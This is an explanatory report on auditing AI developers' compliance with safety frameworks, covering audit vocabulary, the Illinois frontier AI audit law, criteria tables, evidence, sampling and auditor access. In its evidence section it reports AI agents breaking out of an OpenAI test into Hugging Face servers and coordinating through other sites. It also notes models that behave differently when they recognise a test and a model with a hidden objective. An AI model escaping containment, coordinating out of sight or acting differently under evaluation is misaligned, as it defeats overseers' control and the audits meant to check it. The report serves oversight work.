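# Auditing compliance with AI governance guidelines

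## What is a compliance audit of AI guidelines?

A compliance audit of AI guidelines is a systematic check of whether an organisation has followed a written rule for developing or using artificial intelligence. An auditor gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Companies and governments have written many such rules, from voluntary pledges to statutes, and outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone follows them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company's own directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may also have little idea whether their colleagues did what the company promised.

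A company might promise to test each new model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. This promise is a guideline, meaning any written rule for developing or using AI. The company is the auditee, the organisation whose compliance the auditor checks. A criterion is a statement, derived from the guideline, that evidence can show to be met or not met. One criterion might be that every model released this year has a test report dated before its release. The evidence might include the reports, computer logs of the test runs, release records and interviews with engineers. A finding is the auditor's conclusion on one criterion, together with the evidence for it. For example, the auditor might find that four of five models met the criterion, but that testing of the fifth ended nine days after customers got access.

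This vocabulary largely follows *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general auditing handbook from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO also requires that evidence be verifiable, so an engineer's memory of having tested the fifth model is weak evidence until a log or other record confirms it. Auditors have limited time, so they usually work from samples. They can check five models one by one, but they can check only some of thousands of test runs, and confidence in the conclusion then depends on how they picked those runs.

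### Three kinds of guideline

The promise to test could appear in a voluntary commitment, a company's own policy, or a law. Voluntary commitments bind only those who sign them. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety practices that the White House published on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). In December the six agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

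Among self-written guidelines, the most important are frontier AI frameworks, in which a developer publishes its protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. The remaining kind of guideline is statutes. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires certain online platforms and search engines to undergo independent compliance audits. The same promise to test would look much alike in all three kinds of guideline, but they differ in who can demand to see the evidence and in the consequences of a breach.

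Some writers use the word "audit" only for legal duties. Homewood and colleagues use "review" when an outside party checks whether a company follows its own policy, partly because audits tend to be more formal and give more assurance. ISO uses "audit" for both, since its audit criteria can come from an organisation's own policies as well as from statutes. The broader usage seems better for AI, because most of the rules began as voluntary or self-written and the checking involves the same steps either way.

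### What an audit is not

People most often confuse an audit with an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In the example, the evaluation is the biological-weapons test itself. The auditor checks whether the company ran that test on the model it released, and whether it did so before the release. If the company promised only to run the test, it can discover that its model is dangerous, release it anyway and still pass the audit.

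Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations behind them. They distinguish it from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and their audits involve both. Outside testing of a model may involve no verification. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes cases where a developer brings in outsiders for their specialised knowledge, or as extra staff in a busy period, and nobody is checking a claim. So a company can truthfully announce that a third party tested its model when no audit has taken place. A completed test also shows little by itself. It "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for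 Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

An audit can lead to certification. A certifier audits a company against a standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that others can rely on. Anthropic, for example, is certified under ISO 27001, an information security standard. A certificate for the company in the example might confirm that it has a sound procedure for testing before release, but a buyer would still need the audit findings to learn about the fifth model.

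In an inspection, an official visits the company to check current conditions, such as whether the testing team exists and its equipment works. An investigation starts from a suspicion. For example, an employee reports that a model was released untested, and the investigator tries to find out who made that decision and why. An audit can begin without any suspicion, and it also covers models that nobody has complained about. In practice these activities overlap, since an inspector's notes can serve as audit evidence and a bad finding can lead to an investigation.

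Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether a framework, and the way the company carries it out, is enough to contain the risk. A company can comply fully with a weak framework. It then has procedural compliance, because it has carried out the prescribed steps, but it may still lack substantive compliance, which requires the risk to be acceptably low.

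### Internal, customer and third-party audits

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the company's own audit staff or someone working on its behalf checks the test reports. In a second-party audit, the auditor acts for someone with an interest in the company, typically a customer. For example, a bank that plans to build on the company's model might send its own staff. A third-party auditor, which can be a private firm or a government agency, belongs to neither the company nor its business partners.

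Internal auditors know where the records are and can fix problems early, but their employer also wants to release the model on time. A customer auditing a developer has reason to be strict, but mostly about risks to itself. If a stranger misuses the model, the harm falls on people who have no contract with the developer. Of the three kinds of auditor, only a third party could plausibly have the job of protecting those people, and even a third party is only relatively independent, because the developer often pays the fee.

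### The chain from rule to consequence

Every audit regime depends on a chain of five links. With the testing promise, an intact chain looks like this:

1. Rule: the company will test each model for dangerous capabilities before release.
2. Criterion: every model released this year has a report on a biological-weapons test and a cyberattack test, dated before its release.
3. Evidence: the auditor obtains the full list of released models, the reports, the test logs and the release records.
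4. Finding: four models met the criterion and the fifth did not.
5. Consequence: the company withdraws the fifth model until it has tested it, changes its release procedure, and the auditor comes back to check.

A failure in any part of an audit makes the rest worthless, or close to it. An audit first needs a rule that a company can breach. If the company had promised only that it "may" test its models, no conduct could breach the promise and an auditor would have nothing to find. Real frameworks contain such clauses. Homewood and colleagues quote one from Anthropic's 2025 framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on its assessments. They recommend replacing such clauses with stated conditions that trigger the consultation.

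A firm rule may still be too vague to serve as an audit criterion. Someone has to decide which capabilities count as dangerous, whether an update to an old model is a new "model", and whether a preview for a few customers is a "release". OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as "speculative". When terms are this loose, two honest auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same documents, and the company can defend whichever reading suits it. An auditor can then at least report that compliance is impossible to determine, which is more useful than a pass.

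Evidence misleads an auditor most easily when it is incomplete. Suppose that the company provides spotless reports for four models but never mentions a fifth, which it gave to only a handful of clients. The auditor checks everything provided and reports full compliance. Confirming that the company has left out nothing material is what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Interviews can help uncover omissions only if staff are willing to talk. Staff may fear retaliation or worry about their confidentiality agreements, and where their pay rises with the company's value, they have a shared reason to keep quiet about a rushed release.

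The auditor then has to record the finding. An audit firm that gets much of its income from the company may describe the late test as "substantially complete at release", or agree beforehand to leave the fifth model out of scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that outside oversight is really tested when an assessor finds something the developer would rather not hear. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter demands on auditors, but the point still holds.

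Finally, the board may receive an accurate report, do nothing about it, and release the sixth model untested too. Customers could still switch to another company and lawmakers could ask questions if the report were published, but if the board keeps it private, the public is no better off than it would have been without an audit.

### Why publication is not enough

Brundage and colleagues think it is not enough for companies to publish their test results and let everyone judge, although that would be cheaper than an audit. First, much of the relevant material is rightly confidential. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would help people who want one, and a full description of a company's security would help thieves. Second, the material companies can safely publish takes an expert to interpret, and they often publish too little of it. System cards, the reports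 that developers issue alongside new models, frequently omit the methods behind a test and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators.

In the example, the company might publish only that the model scored below the danger threshold. Readers cannot tell from this whether the company ran the test before the release, or whether it tested the version it released. The low score may also reflect safeguards that make the model refuse many dangerous questions, rather than a lack of ability, and evaluators often need a version with few safeguards to find out which. An auditor can check all of this under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor is trustworthy.

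Auditing may also change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and staff told reviewers about problems they had kept from management. They add a reason specific to AI, which is that some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released, so reliable information about competitors matters to them. There is less direct evidence from AI. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This supports outside scrutiny, but the institutes were testing models rather than checking whether developers had kept their promises.

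### The case against

Audits require money and time, and the lost time is probably worse for a company racing its competitors. Managers negotiate the terms, engineers sit through interviews, and lawyers check what information leaves the company. Part of this burden is the same for companies of any size, so it is hardest on small developers. If auditing is optional, only careful companies take on the expense.

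Audits can also expose a company's secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Other industries limit the risk with supervised reading rooms, logs of every file an auditor opens, and access restricted by role. The risk depends on the criterion being audited. To check that tests came before releases, an auditor needs dates, reports and logs, but not the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and the thing most worth stealing. The risk is harder to limit in deeper audits. Audits also create a legal risk, because a report showing that a company knew of a danger and did nothing could later help prove negligence. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer no audit.

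Supporters of auditing should worry most about the objection that audits can create false credibility. An auditor can pass a company that broke its promise. Or the audit can be accurate but narrow, and customers can mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system, a danger Desai stresses. The company in the example could advertise that it "passed an independent safety audit" when the auditor established only that some reports predate some releases. Before the audit, buyers at least knew they were relying on the company's word. Reading rooms and access logs don't solve this problem, which requires auditors who can afford to lose a client and reports that state their limits where buyers will see them.

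### Where the idea came from

Financial auditing is a model for AI auditing because it shows that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive records and publish a conclusion that strangers rely on. It has also failed, and Brundage and colleagues use Enron and Wirecard to illustrate what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a US body to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies, but there are still conflicts of interest and a gap between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors agree to do.

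The practice spread to software through outside tests of algorithms. Specialist firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI now offer audits against standards and laws, including New York City's law on bias audits, but Homewood and colleagues observe that these firms typically have expertise in finished applications rather than in the general-purpose models underneath. Audits of the developers of those models came last. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of compliance with their own frameworks. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels according to how much confidence an audit justifies. They count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, among the first audits to reach even the lowest level. In January 2026 they wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. The White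 House accord followed in September. It called for outside auditors but, as Desai complained, did not define who qualifies as one.

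## How is a written guideline turned into checks an auditor can carry out?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is more specific about auditors than the White House accord, regulating who may do the work, what they may see and what they must report. An auditor still cannot work directly from the Act. Someone must first turn its duties into criteria and decide how serious a departure must be to matter.

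### The Illinois audit clause

Law firms disagree about when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act (SB 315). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 July. The earlier date is right, because Dougherty (2026) reported the signing that day in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Commentary from before the signing can also mislead. In May, the technology trade association NetChoice (2026) testified against a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the enacted Act contains no such ban.

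The audit duty falls on "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

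From then on the company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the company to publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, and to follow it. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit as a check of a company against its own framework. That check is the largest part of the audit, but Section 10 also requires a transparency report with each new model, regular reports to the state's emergency management agency summarizing the risks from models used inside the company, and truthful statements about all of this. The audit need not cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

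The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may pay the auditor a fee only if it doesn't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells the company consulting or model testing could take the job. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest in the report.

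The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read the material on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are ordinary precautions, though an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a finding that the company disputes.

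The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must also describe any material deviations, with the explanation for each and recommendations for improvement. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor must set out the methods, the kind of information reviewed and the people involved, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

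A company that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. According to NYU Stern, New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations that were heavily influenced by industry. In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while NetChoice and other trade groups opposed it.

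### From one duty to five criteria

One of the ten subjects is how the company reviews its risk assessments, and the adequacy of its mitigations, when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. Mitigations are safeguards, such as filters that block questions about making weapons. The duty is indirect. The Illinois General Assembly requires the company to describe its approach to this review and then to comply with its own description, so most of the auditor's criteria have to come from the framework. Suppose that the company with five models has published this clause:

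> Before we deploy a frontier model, or use one extensively within the company, the Safety Committee reviews the risk assessment and decides whether the mitigations are adequate. The chief executive then makes the decision, taking account of the Committee's written recommendation.

The auditor must first define the terms. The company's promise to test left unclear whether a preview for a few customers is a release. The Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is research, development or evaluation. A preview for paying customers therefore counts, but access for outside testers does not. The Act does not define "extensively". The auditor might propose that a model is used extensively if more than a hundred staff use it regularly, and should state that threshold in the report so that readers can object to it.

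The next step is to split the clause into parts that can each fail separately. Homewood and colleagues describe doing this with a control framework, a method common in finance and technology. The framework starts with an objective, which is an outcome that must hold for the company to keep its commitment. Each objective has a list of controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that an auditor can mark as present or absent. In their mock example, the objective is that a model's safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough, stays accurate after release. The controls include two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. The auditor then tests a random selection of controls.

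For the deployment clause, the criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Evidence and test | Pass | Minor deviation | Material deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every model that the company deployed or used extensively has a review. | Billing records, server logs, Committee register. List the models from the logs, then match each to a review. | Every model has a match. | The Committee reviewed a model but filed the record under the wrong name. | A model has no review. |
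| 2. The Committee finished its review before customers or staff got access. | Minutes and access logs. Compare the dates for every model. | Every review came first. | The chair signed the minutes after release, but emails from the time show a finished review. | Access began before the review ended. |
| 3. The Committee had a complete assessment of the version released. | Committee papers, test logs, version numbers. Check that the tests had ended and that the versions match. | The assessment was complete and covered the right version. | The released version contained a small bug fix, and nobody recorded why it was harmless. | Tests were unfinished, or the company later retrained the model or weakened its safeguards. |
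| 4. The Committee reached a reasoned conclusion on whether the mitigations were adequate. | Minutes, recommendation, separate interviews with two members. Look for a conclusion on each risk in the assessment. | Every risk has a conclusion with reasons. | The reasons on one risk are thin, but the papers and both interviews support them. | A serious risk has no conclusion, or the Committee wrote its conclusion before the assessment arrived. |
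| 5. The chief executive took account of the recommendation. | Decision record and emails. Check the order of events and the response to any objection. | The decision came afterwards and answers the Committee's objections. | The record has no date, but emails establish the order. | The chief executive decided first, or overruled the Committee without giving a reason. |

For criterion 1, the auditor builds the list of models from billing records and server logs because a model that bypassed the Committee would not appear in the Committee's own register. For criterion 4, the auditor checks whether the Committee addressed the question of adequacy, but does not answer it for the Committee.

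The Act requires a description of "material deviations" but does not define the term or include a category for minor deviations. In the table, a deviation is material if it could have changed the decision to release, or if it kept a risk from the people deciding. An unfinished test could meet this definition, but a late signature could not. Minor deviations can also add up. If the chair signed late for every model, the Committee may be approving releases after they have happened. Backdated minutes are material even when the review was sound, because the auditor can no longer trust the other minutes.

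The fifth model's testing ended nine days after customers got access. Suppose the Committee met four days before the release, approved the model on interim results and recorded its reasons, and the chief executive followed its recommendation. The model would pass criteria 1, 2, 4 and 5 but have a material deviation on criterion 3. An auditor whose only criterion was "the Committee reviewed each model before release" would have reported no problem.

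The company will probably reply that the finished test showed a low risk, so the early release did no harm. The reply belongs in the report, since the Act requires an explanation of each deviation, but it does not change the finding, because nobody knew the test's result when the Committee met. The auditor might recommend that the release system block access to a model until every planned test is logged as finished.

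It also matters who writes the table, because the company may write both the framework and the checks on it. Homewood and colleagues envisage that the company, or a firm it hires, will identify or design the controls before the review begins. A five-minute meeting with no agenda would satisfy a control such as "a meeting after each release". Brundage and colleagues warn that audit criteria can become box-ticking that companies learn to game, and recommend combining standard requirements for evidence with the auditor's professional judgement. In the example, the auditor uses that judgement when interviewing two Committee members separately and asking what they would have needed to see to refuse a release.

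### What the Act leaves to judgement

The auditor still has to report whether the company "substantially complied" overall. Four of its five models had no deviation. If the fifth was a small update that few customers used, most auditors would probably answer yes. If it was the company's most capable model and most customers used it, four out of five is a misleading score. The Act contains no rule for weighing a deviation in one model against compliance in the others. It is also unclear whether a company with a material deviation can still have substantially complied, since the report has to cover both points and nothing in the Act connects them. It therefore helps to read the deviations before the overall verdict.

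The Act also requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a written set of professional rules. NetChoice objected that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models and that nobody certifies the auditors, so companies would be penalized for failing to do the impossible. It asked legislators to remove the audit requirement or first commission a study of whether anyone could carry out the audit. NYU Stern calls the argument weak because companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the audit is fairly modest.

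NetChoice is right that there is a gap in auditing standards, but it overstates the consequences. ISO's auditing handbook already covers general matters such as sampling and verifying evidence, and checking whether a committee met before a release requires no new science. But auditors have not agreed on questions specific to AI, such as whether they must rerun any of the company's tests, or how far a released model may differ from the tested one. Until they do, two competent firms could do very different amounts of work and both report that they followed accepted standards. Brundage and colleagues conclude from other industries that shared professional standards give readers a common language for findings about very different companies. Without one, the difference between a clean report on one developer and a critical report on another may be due more to the auditors than to the developers.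 Brundage and colleagues also caution that standards often lag behind innovation, and they want AI standards to adapt faster than the rules of financial auditing.

### How a company can comply with a weak framework

Suppose a competitor publishes a different clause: "Leadership considers relevant safety information before major releases." An email to the chief executive the night before a launch would satisfy this clause. An auditor who found the email could truthfully report full compliance, while the company with a Safety Committee would be reported for a material deviation despite making a much more serious effort. The Act requires a framework to describe the company's approach to each of the ten subjects, but sets no minimum standard for that approach.

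The competitor has procedural compliance, but this criterion does not test for substantive compliance. Even the stricter clause, criterion 5, has the same weakness, because the chief executive can overrule the Committee, write down a reason and still pass. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, because the state makes companies disclose and leaves the public and others to judge which models are good or bad.

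Voluntary audits have had similar limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on their commitments to outside audits. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, got 90% for promising annual audits of compliance and expert advice on its assessments. Anthropic got 75% because it limited its roughly annual reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The lowest of the three scores, 50%, went to OpenAI, which promised outside validation of its security controls and stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it followed its framework.

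The penalties in Illinois may make noncommittal wording more common. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to change "will" to "may". Public scrutiny gives companies some reason to keep firm wording, since critics can compare the published frameworks and a company that makes a material change has to publish a justification within 30 days. Nobody knows yet which effect will be stronger, because the Act doesn't require companies to have a framework until 2028.

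NYU Stern accepts this kind of audit as a start, partly because experts still disagree about how to measure safety, but wants other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks themselves. Starting with audits and adding standards later seems right, because an auditor can establish far more reliably that a committee met before a release than that a model is safe enough. The dates and minutes will also be useful whatever standard comes later.

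The Illinois audit leaves some room to criticize a weak framework. The auditor has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, and could write that an email on the night before a launch is a poor control even though the company complied. A company can also promise a result, for example that it will not deploy a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The auditor would then need evidence about the model as well as about the meetings.

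A company can make a vague clause checkable without settling what is safe. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it expected its security measures to "evolve substantially". Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company instead name the sources that would prompt a change, the method for choosing new measures and the person responsible for introducing them. They also propose that auditors end each review with a list of the clauses that were too vague to check. If an auditor published this list every year, a company would find it harder to keep the same vague wording.

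### Criteria from published standards

If a framework has too little detail to audit against, the auditor can look for criteria in any standards the company has promised to follow. The Act requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Its criteria cover assigned responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audits, review by senior management and the correction of failures. Companies can be certified against it, and a market of auditors already exists. In the example, it would help establish who should sit on the Safety Committee and what records the committee should keep. But it does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and each company chooses how much risk to accept, so a certificate would not show whether the biological-weapons test was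 demanding enough.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome, which is close to the Illinois duty, is that the organisation determines whether a system's development or deployment should go ahead. The framework has no pass mark and does not specify what evidence would show that an organisation had made that determination properly. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026) calls it the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, but notes that it is voluntary and that NIST is updating it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) classes both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as tools that organisations mainly use to govern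 themselves.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, fits the Illinois duty best because part of it deals with severe risks from the most capable models. Developers who sign that part agree to define acceptable risk in advance, to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable by that definition, and to report to the EU's AI Office. This would add a useful sixth criterion to the table, that the company had defined "adequate" before it saw the test results. But the developer writes the definition, so it could still be weak. The check on adherence also began as an internal one. Homewood and colleagues note that the Code's third draft recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their own frameworks.

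An auditor could therefore follow ISO on the organisation, NIST on the decision and the EU on the timing of the risk threshold. None of the three defines when a deviation is material rather than minor.

### An early test of a ready-made instrument

Yes-or-no controls work well for clauses about meetings and dates, but poorly for promises to do something well. For such promises, Homewood and colleagues describe a process maturity framework, which grades how well a company runs a process. In their example, a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. The company is at level one of five if it does little or no forecasting. At level three, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results in their decisions. The company complies if it reaches a target level, often level three. Such a framework is expensive to set up, and auditors rarely use one to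 judge compliance.

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built and tried out an instrument of this type for outside assessors. They call the assessment "assurance" rather than "audit" because they want it to begin before a system is in use and to help the organisation improve. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities that the system affects, about each stage of the system's life, and collects data, code and documents. Each topic then gets two grades on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", one for the process and one for the outcome, much like the split between procedural and substantive compliance. A team might score well on process for studying how staff work today, but badly on outcome because the finished tool does not fit that work.

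The system as a whole gets one of four ratings, one of which means that the assessor did not have enough access to judge. Illinois would have done better to include such a rating, because under the Act an auditor can mention missing records in the description of methods but has no standard way to report that the company's compliance is unknown.

The researchers ran two pilots. In the first, they interviewed four people who had worked on a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut the tool down. After revising their questions, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. The interviews revealed problems that a check of the software alone would probably have missed. At the private firm, managers had pushed for the tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite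 little evidence that it was feasible, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

Kim and colleagues also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the instrument and asked for their opinion. Most found it comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily. Three expected errors, partly because assessors differ in skill and judgement, and one of the three thought errors could be "quite severe" for a risky system. One expert considered the instrument less applicable to general-purpose AI, the kind the Illinois Act covers. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

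The two pilots are reasonable evidence that structured interviews can bring real problems to light, but very little evidence that the grades are reliable. Kim and colleagues applied their own instrument. They collected no data, performance records or documentation in either pilot, so they barely tested the half of the instrument that grades outcomes. No second team graded the same systems independently to check whether the results matched. An Illinois auditor deciding whether a company "substantially complied" would need that kind of agreement between assessors, and nobody has yet measured it. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and want studies that follow organisations over time.

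### Gaps in the Illinois text

The Illinois General Assembly did not name an audit standard or tell an agency to write one. NYU Stern suggests that the state's emergency management agency could issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. According to the Transparency Coalition, California has set up a process for writing standards. If Illinois does nothing, the first few audits, carried out by auditors the developers chose, will probably set the pattern for the rest.

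The company also chooses what to redact. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the full version and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why. In the example, the company could hide which test was unfinished by arguing that the detail would help someone who wanted a biological weapon. That might be a fair reason, but a reader would learn only that one model had a material deviation, not how serious it was.

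The state also receives the redacted copy, and the company may apply the same redactions if the attorney general asks to see the report. Legislators exempted unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so they seem to have expected the state to hold some, but they gave it no express right to demand one. The attorney general might get the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue. The auditor knows what was redacted but may be bound by a confidentiality agreement. The Act's whistleblower protections are for employees and don't mention outside auditors.

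The company has no stated duty to carry out the auditor's recommendations or reply to them. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, and the 30 days for publication start only when the company receives it. The company would break no rule by deciding against a release system that waits for the tests to end. It would break its framework if it then released a sixth model on interim results, but the state might not learn of this until the next audit report arrived.

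## What evidence does an auditor need, and how much access?

Illinois entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", and companies and auditors will probably disagree about what that covers. The evidence an auditor needs depends largely on the criterion. A few dates, preferably from sources the Safety Committee doesn't control, are enough to check that the Committee met before a release. But the auditor may have to question the model, read what it wrote during the tests and talk to the people who ran them to check that the Committee had an accurate picture of the model.

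### Documents, test results and logs

A company's written policies establish what staff were supposed to do but are poor evidence of what they actually did. A company can also rewrite a policy after the release being audited, so the auditor needs the dated earlier versions as well.

Decision records, such as minutes and release checklists, show who made a decision, when, and what documents they had. But people write minutes knowing that others may read them later, and the minutes rarely include arguments settled in private conversation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to ask how each document was produced and what incentives its writers had. In the example, chat messages from the week of the fifth model's release might be better evidence than the minutes, because an engineer may have complained there that the tests were still running.

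An auditor can conclude little from a test score alone. A low score can mean that the model didn't know the answers, that it refused to give them, or that a software fault cut them off. To tell these apart, the auditor needs the raw transcripts, which record everything the model received and produced. The company may also have run the test several times and reported only the most reassuring result. An auditor can discover this by asking for every run and repeating some of them. Even complete transcripts may not show how a model normally behaves, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

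System logs are usually the best evidence of timing because computers write them automatically as events happen. One log gives the day the first customer used the fifth model, and another gives the day its testing ended. Logs rarely show why people acted, and an administrator may be able to delete entries unless the logs are tamper-evident. Records of computing use can also reveal a model that the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting, but they consider it technically hard and expect auditors in shallower audits to rely on what the company tells them.

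An incident report shows that a company noticed a problem and responded in some way, but an auditor can conclude almost nothing from a lack of reports. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representative Casar's office wrote to OpenAI that the intrusion apparently happened days before the company knew of it, and that two outside testers had reported other incidents with OpenAI's models. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had not disclosed earlier signs that its agents were using other sites to coordinate.

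The law may not require a report either. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers only "critical safety incidents". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the definition is so narrow that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it. An auditor should therefore ask for the company's internal list of incidents, including those it dismissed as minor, and compare it with what outsiders have reported.

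### How many records to check

Suppose that the company has thousands of records of test runs, and that in some of them the engineers tested the wrong version of the model. Call the share of such records d. If the auditor draws one record at random, it has a 1 − d chance of being clean. The chance that n random records are all clean is (1 − d)^n, so the chance of catching at least one deviation is:

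1 − (1 − d)^n

If 5% of records contain a deviation, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of including at least one. At a deviation rate of 1%, the auditor needs 299 records for the same chance. Dividing three by the deviation rate gives roughly the number of records needed. These calculations assume a large pool of records, so they cannot be used for the company's five models.

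If 5% or more of the records contained deviations, a random sample of 59 would probably include at least one. A sample with none therefore suggests a lower rate, but the remaining records could still contain deviations. Random sampling is a poor way to find a single serious deviation. If there is one among 2,000 records, a sample of 59 has only a 3% chance of including it. Auditors can add records that look suspicious, such as test runs from the days around a release, but should report them separately because they can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

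The formula does not work if the company chooses the records. If 50 of 1,000 records contain deviations, the company could provide the other 950, and the auditor would find no problems. This can happen even when the company is honest, because an engineer trying to help might export only the runs with complete paperwork and leave out the ones the auditor most needs to see. A random draw from an incomplete list has the same flaw. As with the list of models, the auditor should first check the list of records against an independent source, then draw the sample and tell the company which records are in it.

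### Query-only access, internal states and training records

With query-only access, also called black-box access, an auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer does. One dangerous answer shows that the model can give one, but a hundred safe answers are weaker evidence that it can't, because a better question might have produced a dangerous answer. The auditor also has to trust that the model answering is the one the company released.

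A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers to produce an answer. An auditor who can see these intermediate numbers, called internal states, can look for patterns that accompany behavior such as deception. Full (white-box) access includes the model's weights, so the auditor may be able to train the model further and see which abilities emerge. Partial (grey-box) access falls between full access and being able only to query the model.

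Training records list the data used to train a model, along with the dates and computing power of each training run. They could show that the company retrained the fifth model after testing it, or trained it to refuse the exact questions in the test. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. But the records of one training run do not reveal another run that the company has left out.

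### What extra access is worth

Companies resist giving auditors internal access, so it matters whether auditors could make up for the lack of it with other resources. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied each probe's size, how much of the model it could see, and how many queries or transcripts it got. If two combinations of these resources gave the same accuracy, an auditor could trade one resource for another.

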